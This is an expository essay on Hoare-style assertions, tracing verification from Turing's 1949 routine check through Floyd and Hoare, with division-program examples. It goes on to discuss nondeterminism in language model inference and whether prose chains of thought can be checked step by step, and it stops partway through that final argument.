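# Hoare-style assertions and the checking of a language model's reasoning steps

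## How assertions let a program be checked step by step

Hoare-style assertions are claims that a programmer writes between the steps of a program so that a reader can check each step separately and, if every check succeeds, conclude that the whole program does its job. The computer scientists Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare published the method in 1967 and 1969. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can also work in steps, by writing intermediate reasoning called a chain of thought before they answer. This may be four lines of arithmetic for a school word problem or many pages for a hard proof. The question is whether a reader can check a chain of thought in the same way, one step at a time, and then conclude that the whole is correct. Most of its steps are prose, and no interpreter (the software that runs a program) determines what a sentence does. How much that matters depends on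 why the method works for programs.

### Turing's column sums

Alan Turing proposed something close to the method in 1949, in a three-page paper called *Checking a Large Routine*. He presented it on 24 June at the inaugural conference of EDSAC, an early computer at Cambridge, according to the Turing Archive's catalogue record *AMT/B/8*. Turing asked how one can make sure that a routine, meaning a program, is right. He proposed that the programmer also write down definite assertions that someone else can check individually, so that "the man who checks" would not have too hard a job (quoted in the course slides *Software Specification*).

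He explained the point with a sum, which Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces from the original:

```
 1374
 5906
 6719
 4337
 7768
-----
26104
```

Given only the total, the checker has to redo the whole addition at once, because each column passes a carry to the next. Turing then supplied the column totals. The units add up to 34, the tens to 17, the hundreds to 29 and the thousands to 23. He wrote the last digits of these totals in one row, 3974, and the carries in a row below, 2213, shifted one place to the left. The checker now has four short sums, such as 3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29, and one addition at the end, 3974 + 22130 = 26104. The checker doesn't have to remember carries between columns, and a mistake in adding the hundreds shows up in that column's total.

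Turing's program computed the factorial of a number n by repeated addition, with one loop inside another. He drew it as a flow diagram, marked certain points with letters, and tabulated what each line of the computer's store should contain at each point. To check the entry for point B, the checker reasons roughly as follows. At B, the line for u contains r!, the factorial of r. The next box copies u into v, so the table should show r! in the line for v at the following point, C. Turing remarked that the checker could take the columns "in any order and quite independently". Bowen notes in *The Impact of Alan Turing* that the checker, a person in Turing's paper, would most likely be software today.

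Later writers gave the parts of this scheme fixed names. A *state* is the values of all of a program's variables at one moment, for example r = 12 and q = 1. An *assertion* is a claim, attached to a point in a program or an argument, that should hold whenever that point is reached. An assertion usually fits many states. For example, "r is less than 5" fits any state where r is below 5, whatever the values of the other variables. A *specification* states what a whole program should do. It consists of a precondition, which covers the state in which the program starts, and a postcondition, which covers the state in which it stops.

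A *Hoare triple*, written {P} C {Q}, means that if the assertion P holds before the command or program C runs, and C finishes, then the assertion Q holds afterwards. Hoare originally put the braces around the program. Apt and Olderog (2019) explain in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* that the modern form, with braces around the assertions, lets a programmer insert assertions anywhere in the program text. In the triple {x = 3} x := x + 1 {x = 4}, for example, the sign := gives the variable on the left the value on the right.

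### Floyd's condition on every command

Eighteen years after Turing's talk, Floyd arrived at the same idea. He credited it to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn, particularly to an unpublished paper by Gorn. Floyd contributed a formal standard that a set of assertions must meet to count as a proof.

In *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), Floyd treated a program as a flowchart, a set of commands joined by arrows, or edges, that show how control can pass from one to another. He attached a proposition to every edge and asserted that it holds whenever control takes that edge. His first example adds n numbers, a₁ to aₙ, using a counter i and a running total S. The proposition on the edge into the loop's test includes the conditions that S equals the sum of a₁ to aᵢ₋₁ and that i is at most n + 1. On the edge to the halt command, i equals n + 1, so S is the sum of all n numbers.

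Nothing so far stops a programmer from labelling the last edge with whatever he would like to be true. Floyd therefore imposed a condition on each command. A *verification condition* is the logical formula that someone must prove for one step to carry its first assertion to its second. The condition depends on the kind of command:

- For an assignment x := f, with P on the edge in and Q on the edge out, Q must follow from the claim that there was some old value x₀ for which P held, and that x now equals f computed with x₀.
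- For a test of a condition b, P together with b must imply the proposition on the "yes" edge, and P together with the denial of b must imply the proposition on the "no" edge.
- Where two edges carrying P₁ and P₂ join, each of P₁ and P₂ must imply the proposition on the edge that leaves the join.
- Start and halt commands have nothing to prove.

Floyd called a rule that produces such conditions a semantic definition, because it fixes what a command means by fixing what may be proved about it. He judged a semantic definition by whether it is consistent and complete. A *counterexample* to the labelling of one command is a choice of entrance and variable values for which the entrance proposition is true when control arrives and the exit proposition is false when control leaves. A semantic definition is *consistent* if no labelling that satisfies its verification condition has a counterexample,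 and *complete* if every labelling that fails the condition has one.

Informally, a consistent definition never passes a bad step, and a complete one never rejects a good step. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejected everything would be consistent and one that accepted everything would be complete. Floyd required consistency in all cases and considered completeness desirable but sometimes unattainable. Any checker of reasoning steps, whether in prose or code, can pass a bad step or reject a good one.

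### Hoare's rules for program text

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to ordinary program text, and said that the treatment was essentially Floyd's. This let a proof follow the structure of the program, with one rule for each way of building a larger program from smaller ones. Apt and Olderog give this as the main reason the approach spread to almost every kind of programming language. The rules for a small language with assignments, sequences and loops fit in a table, where P[x := f] stands for the assertion P with every x replaced by the expression f.

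| Rule | What one needs first | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | nothing | {P[x := f]} x := f {P} |
| Consequence | P implies P₁; {P₁} C {Q₁}; Q₁ implies Q | {P} C {Q} |
| Composition | {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} | {P} C₁; C₂ {Q} |
| Loop | {P and B} C {P} | {P} while B do C {P and not B} |

The assignment rule works backwards, from what should be true after an assignment to what must have been true before it. Suppose x = 4 should hold after x := x + 1. Replacing x with x + 1 gives x + 1 = 4, so x must have been 3. The rule works because the assignment gives x the value that the expression f had just before it, so whatever is true of x afterwards must have been true of f before. Hoare required that evaluating f have no side effects, since otherwise computing f could change another variable in the assertion P. Apt and Olderog trace the rule to James King's doctoral thesis,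 also from 1969.

Floyd's condition runs the other way, from the assertion before to the assertion after. Written as a triple it is

{P} x := f {for some x₀, P[x := x₀] and x = f[x := x₀]}

where x₀ stands for the old value of x. Take P to be x = 3 and the command to be x := x + 1 again. Afterwards there is some x₀ with x₀ = 3 and x = x₀ + 1, so x = 4. The old value needs a name because the assignment has overwritten it. One of the examples on Leroy's slides makes this clearer. If y = 2x holds and the program then sets x to 0, the relation between x and y is gone, but something of it remains: there is some x₀ with y = 2x₀, which means that y is even.

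The substitution in Hoare's assignment rule is easy to apply in the wrong direction. Applying it forwards turns x = 3 before x := x + 1 into x + 1 = 3 afterwards, which gives x = 2 instead of 4.

The rule of composition chains steps together, and it requires the assertion after the first command to be the same formula as the assertion before the second. When the two differ, the rule of consequence can connect them, but only if someone proves in ordinary logic that the first implies the second. A proof in Hoare's system therefore consists of pattern matching, which Hoare noted anyone can check by looking at the text, and a set of implications about numbers or whatever else the program handles. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) described his rules as a device for easily extracting those implications from a program that already has enough assertions.

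The loop rule relies on a *loop invariant*, an assertion that holds before a loop and after every pass through it. If P holds before the loop, and the loop body always restores P by the end of a pass, then P holds after any number of passes, including none. When the loop stops, its condition B is false, so P and not-B both hold.

### Dividing 17 by 5

Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y using only subtraction. It leaves the quotient in q and the remainder in r, and all the variables hold nonnegative whole numbers.

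```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := 1 + q
```

The specification has no precondition (Hoare wrote "true" in its place). Its postcondition is that r is less than y and that x = r + y·q. With x = 17 and y = 5, the run goes like this:

| Moment | r | q | r + 5·q | Is 5 ≤ r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 17 | 0 | 17 | yes |
| After pass 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 | yes |
| After pass 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 | yes |
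| After pass 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 | no |

The loop invariant is x = r + y·q. With x = 17 and y = 5, r and q change on every pass, but r + 5·q stays at 17. When the loop stops, r is 2, which is less than 5, and 17 = 2 + 5·3.

The table covers one run, and programmers do use assertions to check individual runs. When Hoare joined Microsoft's research laboratory after retiring from Oxford, he was surprised to find developers evaluating assertions during overnight tests to catch errors close to where they occurred. A proof has to cover all values of x and y, so it requires reasoning about the loop body without running it.

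The assignment rule makes the reasoning almost mechanical, starting from the end of the pass:

1. After the pass, x = r + y·q should hold.
2. The last command is q := 1 + q. Before it, x = r + y·(1 + q) must hold.
3. The command before that is r := r − y. Before it, x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q) must hold.

At the start of a pass one knows the invariant, and one knows that y ≤ r, because the loop has just tested it. The verification condition for the body is therefore:

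if x = r + y·q and y ≤ r, then x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q).

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives (r − y) + y + y·q. The two y's cancel, leaving r + y·q, which equals x by assumption. The cancellation depends on the test y ≤ r, because Hoare's variables cannot be negative and his axiom that (r − y) + y = r applies only when y is no larger than r. For example, r = 12 and q = 1 at the start of the second pass. The invariant gives 12 + 5·1 = 17, and the formula to prove gives (12 − 5) + 5·2 = 17.

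Two implications complete the proof. Before the loop, the program sets r to x and q to 0, so the invariant becomes x = x + y·0, which is true for every x and y. After the loop, the invariant holds and y ≤ r is false, and those two facts are the postcondition. Hoare's formal version has twelve lines, of which the first and sixth are facts of arithmetic and the rest each apply one of the four rules.

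The invariant is false between the two assignments in every pass. After r := r − y in the first pass, r is 12 but q is still 0, so r + 5·q is 12, not 17. The invariant only has to hold when the loop makes its test. Between the assignments, the right assertion is x = r + y·(1 + q), from item 2 of the list, which holds here because 12 + 5·1 = 17.

### A faulty line

Suppose the programmer writes q := 2 + q where the correct program has q := 1 + q. The assertions before and after the loop stay the same. The initial assignments still establish the invariant, and the invariant together with r < y is still the postcondition. The trouble is in the loop body. Working backwards as before, the condition becomes:

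if x = r + y·q and y ≤ r, then x = (r − y) + y·(2 + q).

The right-hand side now expands to r + y·q + y, which is too large by y, so the condition fails for every y above zero. The first pass of the 17-by-5 run is a counterexample in Floyd's sense. On entry, r = 17 and q = 0, so 17 = 17 + 5·0 and 5 ≤ 17 are both true. On exit, r = 12 and q = 2, so the right-hand side is 12 + 5·2 = 22 instead of 17.

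If the programmer has also written down the middle assertion, x = r + y·(1 + q), the checker can tell which command is wrong, much as Turing's column totals show which column to add again. The subtraction passes because it leads from the invariant to the middle assertion, as before. The assignment to q fails because the middle assertion holds at r = 12 and q = 0, but the invariant does not hold after q := 2 + q. With assertions only at the loop's test, the checker would learn that the body is wrong but not which command.

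A test might have missed this error. With x = 3 and y = 5, the faulty program never enters the loop and correctly returns quotient 0 and remainder 3. The verification condition still fails, because it covers every state that satisfies the invariant and the loop's test.

A failed condition does not always mean that the program is faulty. For the correct program with x = 17 and y = 5, a programmer might propose q ≤ 3 as the loop invariant. The claim is true, since q never exceeds 3 in the table above. But nobody can prove that the loop body preserves it, because q ≤ 3 alone also allows the state r = 17, q = 3, and one more pass from there gives q = 4. The program never reaches that state. To make the claim provable, the programmer has to strengthen it, for example by adding 17 = r + 5·q, which excludes that state. Then if r is at least 5, 5·q is at most 12, so q is at most 2 before the pass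 and at most 3 after it.

### Why the local checks add up

Each verification condition concerns one command, while the conclusion concerns a whole run of any length. Floyd connects the two by induction on the number of commands executed. Suppose control enters the program by an edge whose proposition is true. Then after zero commands, control is on an edge with a true proposition. Suppose the same holds after k commands. The verification condition of the next command guarantees that if control leaves that command, it leaves by an edge whose proposition is true. So control is on an edge with a true proposition after k + 1 commands, and by induction after any number. If the program halts, the proposition on the edge to the halt command, which is the postcondition, is true at that point.

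The work of checking grows with the length of the program's text, regardless of how long the program runs. Dividing 17 by 5 takes three passes through the loop and dividing 17 million by 5 takes 3.4 million, but the checker has the same few conditions to prove in both cases.

The argument works because each condition covers every state that fits the entrance proposition, no matter how the program reached it. The drawback is that whoever checks a command may use only what its entrance proposition contains. If a fact from the beginning of the program matters at the end, every assertion in between has to include it. Turing's carries have the same role, because once they are written down, a person can add the hundreds without remembering the tens.

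The induction also fails if any single step fails. In the faulty division program, every condition outside the loop body is provable, including the last one, but the program still ends with r = 2 and q = 6, which makes r + 5·q equal to 32. A correct final step shows only that the conclusion follows from the assertion before it, so it gives no reason to believe the answer if an earlier step failed to establish that assertion.

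### What a proof leaves open

The first gap appears with division by zero. If y is 0 and x is 17, each pass subtracts 0 from r, so r stays at 17 while q increases by 1. The invariant 17 = 17 + 0·q holds on every pass, but the test 0 ≤ 17 always succeeds, so the loop never stops. Hoare's triple is still true, even with no precondition, because a triple covers only runs that finish. In the standard terms, which Apt and Olderog give, *partial correctness* means that every run that starts in a state satisfying the precondition and terminates ends in a state satisfying the postcondition. *Total correctness* also requires every run that starts in a state satisfying the precondition to terminate.

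Proving termination takes a separate argument, which Turing had already given. The programmer names a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease for ever. For the factorial program, Turing used 2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k, where r and s count the passes through the two loops and k depends on the point reached in the flow diagram. The large multipliers ensure that progress in the outer loop outweighs any restart of the inner one. Floyd generalised this by attaching a function to each edge of the flowchart, with values in a well-ordered set, which has no infinite decreasing sequence. His paper ends with a division algorithm of the same kind as Hoare's, and its precondition includes Y > 0.

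For Hoare's program, Apt and Olderog use r as the decreasing quantity. They require y > 0 at the start and add y > 0 and r ≥ 0 to the invariant. Each pass then lowers r by y, and r cannot fall below zero. In the example, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2. The invariant has to include y > 0 because, as explained above, whoever checks the loop body may not use that fact otherwise.

The specification can also be wrong, and Hoare wrote in 2009 that verification "cannot protect against errors in the specification itself". His own example from 1969 shows how easily a specification can require too little. Without the requirement that r be less than y, the two assignments r := x and q := 0 satisfy what remains, since 17 = 17 + 5·0. Even the full postcondition relates only the final values of the variables, so a program is free to change x and y. A program that sets x to 0, y to 1, r to 0 and q to 0 therefore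 meets the specification on every input without dividing anything. Naming the starting values in the precondition and using those names in the postcondition fixes this. Hoare did call his postcondition a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness.

Someone has to find the invariants. The assignment rule automatically produces the assertions inside straight-line code, as it did for the body of the division loop, but it does not produce the loop's invariant, x = r + y·q. Floyd proposed that the programmer label the entrances and one edge in each innermost loop, and that a machine fill in the remaining propositions and try to prove the conditions. Such tools now exist, including Why3. Filliâtre gives Turing's factorial program in Why3's language in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*. Besides the specification, his first version contains one invariant and one decreasing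 quantity for each of the two loops. The outer invariant is that r lies between 0 and n and that u equals r!, which is close to what Turing had written in his table.

The last limit, which comes from logic, is that Hoare's rules cannot prove every correct triple. They are sound, which corresponds to Floyd's consistency. If the implications that a proof uses are true, so is the triple it proves. However, the rules are not complete. For example, {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1} is correct, and the assignment rule reduces proving it to showing that 0 ≠ 1. None of Hoare's four rules can show this, because they cover programs and not facts about numbers. Adding axioms for arithmetic would be enough in this simple case. But no proof system whose axioms and rules a machine can list proves all the true statements of arithmetic and no false ones, so some correct triples would remain unprovable whichever axioms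 one chose.

Stephen Cook's answer, which Apt and Olderog set out, was to separate the two sources of difficulty. He assumed that a prover can use any true assertion without having to prove it, and that the assertion language can describe exactly which states a program can reach from any given precondition. Under these assumptions, Hoare's rules prove every triple about these simple programs that is true in the sense of partial correctness. Logicians call this *relative completeness*, meaning that any failure to prove a true triple comes from the logic of the assertions rather than the rules for programs. The second assumption is needed because the proofs of some true triples require an intermediate assertion that the chosen language cannot express. Floyd had attached the same kind of proviso to his condition for assignments, which is complete only if the deductive system behind it is complete.

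## What execution supplies, and how much of it is determinism

A computer can execute a program, and it normally does the same thing every time it gets the same input. Language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions. It is tempting to conclude that Hoare's method depends on determinism and so cannot apply to them. But "deterministic execution" combines four things:

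- a fixed set of states
- a *transition relation*, which is the set of before-and-after state pairs that a step allows, as fixed by the language's definition
- at most one possible next state from any given state, which is all that *deterministic* means
- a machine that can run the step cheaply

Hoare's method needs the set of states and the transition relation. It works without determinism and without a machine.

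### States and transitions

An assertion is a claim about states, so its meaning depends on which states are possible. Amadio (2025), in *Operational methods in semantics*, defines a small programming language in which a state gives every variable a whole number. One of his assertions is that x = 3 and some y satisfies z > y > x. It is true in exactly the states where x is 3 and z is at least 5. If variables could also hold fractions, z = 4 would fit as well, with y = 3.5. A proof step from this assertion to z ≥ 5 would then be wrong, even though the assertion and the program are the same.

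The transition relation for x := x + 1 pairs each state with the state in which x is larger by one and every other variable is the same. Amadio uses such relations to define when a triple {A} S {B} is true: exactly when B holds in every state that S can lead to from a state in which A holds. If the language's definition left open whether x := x + 1 may also change y, nobody could say whether {y = 2} x := x + 1 {y = 2} is true.

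Hamlet and Mills (1984), in *Functional Analysis of Programs*, point out that Floyd's verification conditions already rely on a tacit definition of this kind, since otherwise talk of executing the program makes no sense. One way to supply the definition is to specify separately how each statement changes the state, and then prove that Hoare's rules agree with it. The other is to take Hoare's rules as the definition, which leaves nothing to prove about them, so a program proof only calculates their consequences. Hamlet and Mills complain that textbooks usually assume the separate definition, skip the proof of agreement, and still present their results as facts about what programs do. Either way, the meaning of a step has to come from somewhere other than the person who wrote it.

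Assertions can be checked without running the program on a machine. Turing's checker was a person with a table, and the proof about dividing x by y in the previous section involved no runs. Sitnikovski's *Tutorial Implementation of Hoare Logic in Haskell* (2021) separates the code that evaluates programs from the code that applies Hoare's rules, which deduces facts about a program without fully evaluating it. Running a program also cannot replace the proof. Hamlet and Mills note that tracing a program step by step is easy only for a known input, because otherwise the initial state is unknown. Even with a known input, a run may take too long to finish. Hoare's program would need 10³⁰ passes through its loop to divide 10³⁰ by 1, which would take about 30 trillion years at a billion passes per second.

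### Programs that may choose

Amadio's language is deterministic because at most one of its execution rules applies in any situation. His definition of a true triple covers every state S can lead to, however many there are, so it doesn't rely on determinism.

Apt and Olderog give the simplest case, a statement "S₁ or S₂", which executes either S₁ or S₂ without saying which. They credit the statement and its proof rule to work by Lauer in 1971:

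If {P} S₁ {Q} and {P} S₂ {Q}, then {P} S₁ or S₂ {Q}.

A postcondition of a nondeterministic choice has to hold after both options. For example, to prove that x ≥ 1 after running "x := 1 or x := 2" with no precondition, one has to show, by the assignment rule, that 1 ≥ 1 and 2 ≥ 1. Both are true. To prove that x = 1 afterwards, one would need 1 = 1 and 2 = 1. The second equation is false, and so is the triple {true} x := 1 or x := 2 {x = 1}. A run of the program may still end with x = 1, and if every run happens to take the first option, a tester could run the program for a year without seeing the error.

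Programmers sometimes leave a choice open on purpose. Edsger Dijkstra designed a language for this in 1975, partly so that arbitrary choices could wait until someone implemented the program. In his notation, a program for the larger of two numbers looks like this:

```
if x ≥ y → max := x
 □ y ≥ x → max := y
fi
```

The computer may execute any line whose condition is true. When x and y are equal, both conditions are true and it may execute either one. To prove the program correct, one assumes each condition in turn and checks the assignment next to it. If x ≥ y, then setting max to x makes max at least as large as both numbers and equal to one of them. The other line works the same way with x and y exchanged. For total correctness, one must also show that at least one condition always holds, as it does here, because the program fails if none does.

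Nondeterminism does make some proofs harder. Consider a loop that starts with x = 1 and adds 1 to x on each pass. Once x is greater than 10, the loop may instead set x to 0 and stop. If the loop stops, x is 0, and Hoare's logic can prove this in the usual way. But the loop runs for ever if it always adds 1. Proving that it stops requires the extra assumption of *fairness*, which is that the computer will eventually take any option that remains available.

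Programs that run at the same time and share variables are a more serious complication. Starting from x = 0, the programs "x := x + 1; x := x + 1" and "x := 2" each end with x = 2 when run alone. When they run together, x can end as 4, 3 or 2, depending on whether x := 2 comes before, between or after the two additions. The proof that the additions give 2 relies on x being 1 between them, and the other program can make that false. Someone who checks each step separately therefore has to know that nothing else changes the variables between steps.

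The logic also extends to programs that choose at random. Apt and Olderog describe a system by den Hartog and de Vink (2002) whose assertions can include probabilities. Suppose x is 1 and a program adds 1 to it with probability 1/3 and 2 with probability 2/3. The triple's postcondition is that x = 2 with probability 1/3 and x = 3 with probability 2/3. To prove it, one finds a postcondition for each option and combines the two in proportion to the options' probabilities. Den Hartog and de Vink proved the system sound, but they proved it relatively complete only for programs without loops and for a restricted set of postconditions.

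### What one run settles

If a deterministic program divides 17 by 5 correctly once, it always will, so one run is enough to check that input. A nondeterministic program such as "x := 1 or x := 2" can end with x = 1 on one run and x = 2 on the next, even from the same state, so one run doesn't show what the next will do.

A single failing run is a counterexample to a triple, whether or not the program is deterministic. If the program is deterministic, anyone can reproduce the failure by starting from the same state, which makes the cause much easier to find. A failure in a nondeterministic program may not recur for days. One run can prove even less when the postcondition is probabilistic. A run of the random program above that ends with x = 2 fits the stated probabilities but also many others, so a tester would need many runs and some statistics.

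Many languages let programmers put assertions in their code. When a run reaches an assertion, the computer checks it in the current state and raises an error if it is false. In the faulty division program from the previous section, a check of the loop invariant would raise an error after the first pass on inputs 17 and 5, but would raise none on 3 and 5. Such a check covers only the states that the run reaches, whereas the verification condition for the same invariant exposes the error without any run.

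Testing every input is seldom feasible. If x and y are 32-bit numbers, there are 2⁶⁴ pairs of them, and testing a billion pairs per second would take more than 580 years. But run-time checks have the advantage of testing the program together with the actual compiler and processor, which proofs from Hoare's rules don't cover.

### Proofs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer based an objection to program verification on this omission. In *Program verification* (1988), he distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which he regarded as causal models of those structures. He argued that deductive proof is appropriate for algorithms but not for programs, because a computer is a physical system and people can know what it will do only with the uncertainty of any other empirical claim. Fetzer concluded that the success of verification as a completely reliable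 method "is not even a theoretical possibility".

Hoare discussed the gap between proofs and machines in his original paper. A real computer can only store numbers up to some maximum, and he listed three things that may happen when a result exceeds it. Under the strict interpretation, the operation never completes. With a firm boundary, the result is the maximum. In modulo arithmetic, the count starts again from zero. Hoare illustrated this with a computer whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, where 2 + 3 has no result under the strict interpretation, is 3 with a firm boundary, and is 1 in modulo arithmetic.

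His nine axioms of arithmetic are true under all three treatments, so a proof that uses only those axioms holds on any of these machines. Other proofs depend on the treatment. For example, the triple {true} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} is true of ordinary nonnegative whole numbers. On the tiny computer, it is still true with a firm boundary, where 3 + 1 is 3, and under the strict interpretation, where a run that starts with x = 3 never finishes. It is false in modulo arithmetic, where 3 + 1 is 0. Hoare proposed adding an axiom for the relevant treatment and stating it as a precondition for using the program. The proof then holds only on machines that satisfy this axiom, and anyone who moves the program to another machine can see which parts depend on it.

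Hoare suggested that one might also prove that the compiler and hardware conform to the axioms, starting from axioms about circuits. Confidence in the program would then be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Fetzer's objection applies to the circuit axioms too, because they describe an ideal circuit rather than a particular piece of silicon.

Supporters of verification replied angrily. A letter to the journal that had published Fetzer's article, under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*, called the article "not a serious scientific analysis". It said that Fetzer had misrepresented the field's goals and wrongly assumed that verification is meant to provide an absolute guarantee. Hoare's paper supports the letter on this point. Fetzer was right that no proof about a program text can establish how a physical machine will behave, but Hoare had claimed only that the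 results follow if the machine conforms. A conditional guarantee is still valuable because it rules out the program's logic as a cause of failure.

### A language model as a program

The software that runs a language model is itself a program, and in its simplest mode it comes close to having all four features of deterministic execution. A model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a score for every token it knows, using the text so far and its *weights*, the numbers that it acquired in training. In *greedy decoding*, or decoding at temperature zero, the software always adds the token with the highest score:

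```
text := prompt
while text is unfinished do
    text := text + best(text)
```

Here best(text) is the highest-scoring next token. The states are texts, and the weights and code determine the one text that follows each. One can prove properties of this program with Hoare's rules. For example, "the text begins with the prompt" is a loop invariant, because adding a token at the end doesn't change the beginning.

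In practice, greedy decoding is less repeatable than the three lines suggest. The best-known demonstration is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The company gave an open model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

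The cause is that the hardware violates Hoare's third axiom, (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). Computers store the fractions in a language model as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, and the axiom is false for these numbers. For example, a computer gives 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰). (Hoare's paper covered only whole numbers and listed fractional arithmetic among the topics it left out.) A model's scores come from long sums of floating-point numbers. A server handles requests from many users in a batch, and its software adds the numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. The scores therefore vary slightly with how busy the server is. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this variation can change which one ranks first.

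Thinking Machines Lab found that repeating a matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results each time, and that a server that receives the same set of requests gives the same outputs. The unpredictable order in which the many parts of a graphics processor finish, which had been a common explanation, plays no role here. The model is unpredictable for a single user only because that user doesn't know what everyone else is asking. When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

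Determinism therefore depends partly on what one counts as the state. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) write a model's output as a function of the prompt, the random seed, the weights, the hardware and software settings, and the batch. If the state includes all of these, only one next token is possible. If it leaves out the batch, several may be possible, and an assertion about the output has to hold for each of them, as it would for each outcome of the program "x := 1 or x := 2".

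### How much the text varies

A changed token early in a text usually changes the rest. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens of output each. The two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they soon had little in common. The final answer is much more stable than the wording. Xin and colleagues gave two open models 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load:

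| Model | Problems where the text changed | Problems where the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

The share of correct answers varied by at most 0.3 percentage points across the three loads.

On a server without other users, repeated runs almost always produce the same text. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), greedy decoding with two small models was exactly reproducible when the server handled one request at a time. With other traffic, 4 of 12 test conditions produced more than one text in 20 attempts. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that reruns with the same software differed on 0.86% of prompts. Switching to a mathematically equivalent routine for the attention calculation changed the text on 39% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model. Replaying a run exactly therefore requires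 a record of the software as well as the prompt and the weights.

Exact repeatability also slows a server much less than it used to. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of the requests needed a repeatable output, the server had to switch to slower routines for all of them, and its speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Xin and colleagues' system, from November 2026, makes every request repeatable and takes 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard settings.

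People who use a commercial model over the internet have less control. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), "results will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature zero. The Claude model in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) did not accept a temperature, and according to DeepSeek's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), the setting has no effect on its reasoning model, R1. When that study sent R1 the same question twice, the model gave the same correct answer both times, but the derivations differed token by token. A reader who wants to check a chain of thought therefore has to check the one the model wrote, since asking again may produce a different one.

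Choosing tokens at random doesn't prevent replay in principle, because software generates the random numbers from a starting number, the seed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports a test at temperature 1, where tokens are chosen at random. On the researchers' own server, all 34 calls gave identical results when repeated with the same seed. On a hosted service, none of the 4 calls did, though the service may have ignored the seed.

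### True triples about false sentences

Suppose, then, that someone runs a model with repeatable routines, so that the same prompt always leads to the same text. Suppose also that after the words "Dividing 17 by 5 leaves a remainder of", the token with the highest score is "3". The following triple is then true:

{the text is "Dividing 17 by 5 leaves a remainder of"} add the best token {the text is "Dividing 17 by 5 leaves a remainder of 3"}

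One run is enough to confirm the triple, and every later run will give the same result. The triple correctly describes which token the software adds, but the resulting sentence is false because the remainder is 2. In the Feynman experiment, by contrast, the software gave two different continuations, and both are true because Queens is part of New York City.

One could write a postcondition about the truth of the sentence, for example that the number after "remainder of" is the remainder when the first number is divided by the second. But the person writing it would have to define what the words mean, because the decoding program's transition relation only connects texts with longer texts. In Hoare's division program, the command r := r − y subtracts y from r, so a reader who knows the language knows what r will be. If a model writes "now subtract 5 from 12", nothing in the definition of the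 decoding program makes the next number 7. The next number depends on the weights, which may make 8 more likely.

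## What counts as a state and a step in prose reasoning

To check a prose step such as "so the number is even" the way one checks a command, a reader must know what corresponds to the state, the command and the assertions in a Hoare triple.

### Filling in the triple

State, step and assertion are easy to tell apart in the division program, where the commands change the values of r and q and the assertions describe those values.

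Now take a two-sentence argument: "n is an even number. So n² is divisible by 4." The second sentence does nothing to n. All that changes is the list of claims, which now has two entries instead of one. One could call that list the state and treat the second sentence as a command that adds an entry:

{the list contains "n is even"} add "n² is divisible by 4" {the list contains "n² is divisible by 4"}

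This triple is true, but it would still be true with 3 in place of 4, because writing a sentence down always puts it on the list. The reader wants to know whether the first claim, P, implies the second, Q. It does, because n = 2k for some whole number k, so n² = 4k². Hoare's rule of consequence relies on ordinary logic to establish such implications. The step can also be treated as a command that does nothing, with P before it and Q after it. That triple is true exactly when P implies Q. Checking this kind of argument is therefore more like checking a proof than a program.

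Some linguists treat sentences as instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) describes a theory in which each sentence updates what the hearer knows. If a hearer knows nothing about three claims, p, q and r, there are eight possible combinations of true and false. "Not p" removes four of them, and "q or not r" then removes one more. The encyclopedia calls these updates tests, because they can only remove possibilities. The assignment z := x, by contrast, can turn a state with x = 12 and z = 3 into one where both are 12, which the hearer may already have ruled out. In this theory, a new premise usually removes some possibilities, but a valid conclusion removes none. For example, once the hearer knows that n is even, n² is divisible by 4 in every remaining possibility.

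Early claims in such an argument stay true because nothing overwrites them. "n is even" can still be used ten sentences later, whereas r = 17 in the division program is true before the loop and false after one pass. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) argued that mistakes are much easier to find in a line of reasoning than in a line of code, because a line of reasoning depends in principle on at most two earlier lines, which it cites, while a line of code depends on every other line in the system. Ordinary prose seldom cites the earlier lines it depends on, so whoever checks a chain of thought usually has to work out which earlier claims a step uses.

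### An argument that prose has no verification conditions

Hoare wrote in 1969 that one can in principle find out all the consequences of running a program "from the text of the program itself". There is a simple argument that this is impossible for prose:

1. Checking a step requires a relation between what holds before it and what holds after it, and something other than the checker has to fix that relation.
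2. The text of a prose step does not fix one.
3. So nobody can generate a verification condition from the text of a prose step alone.

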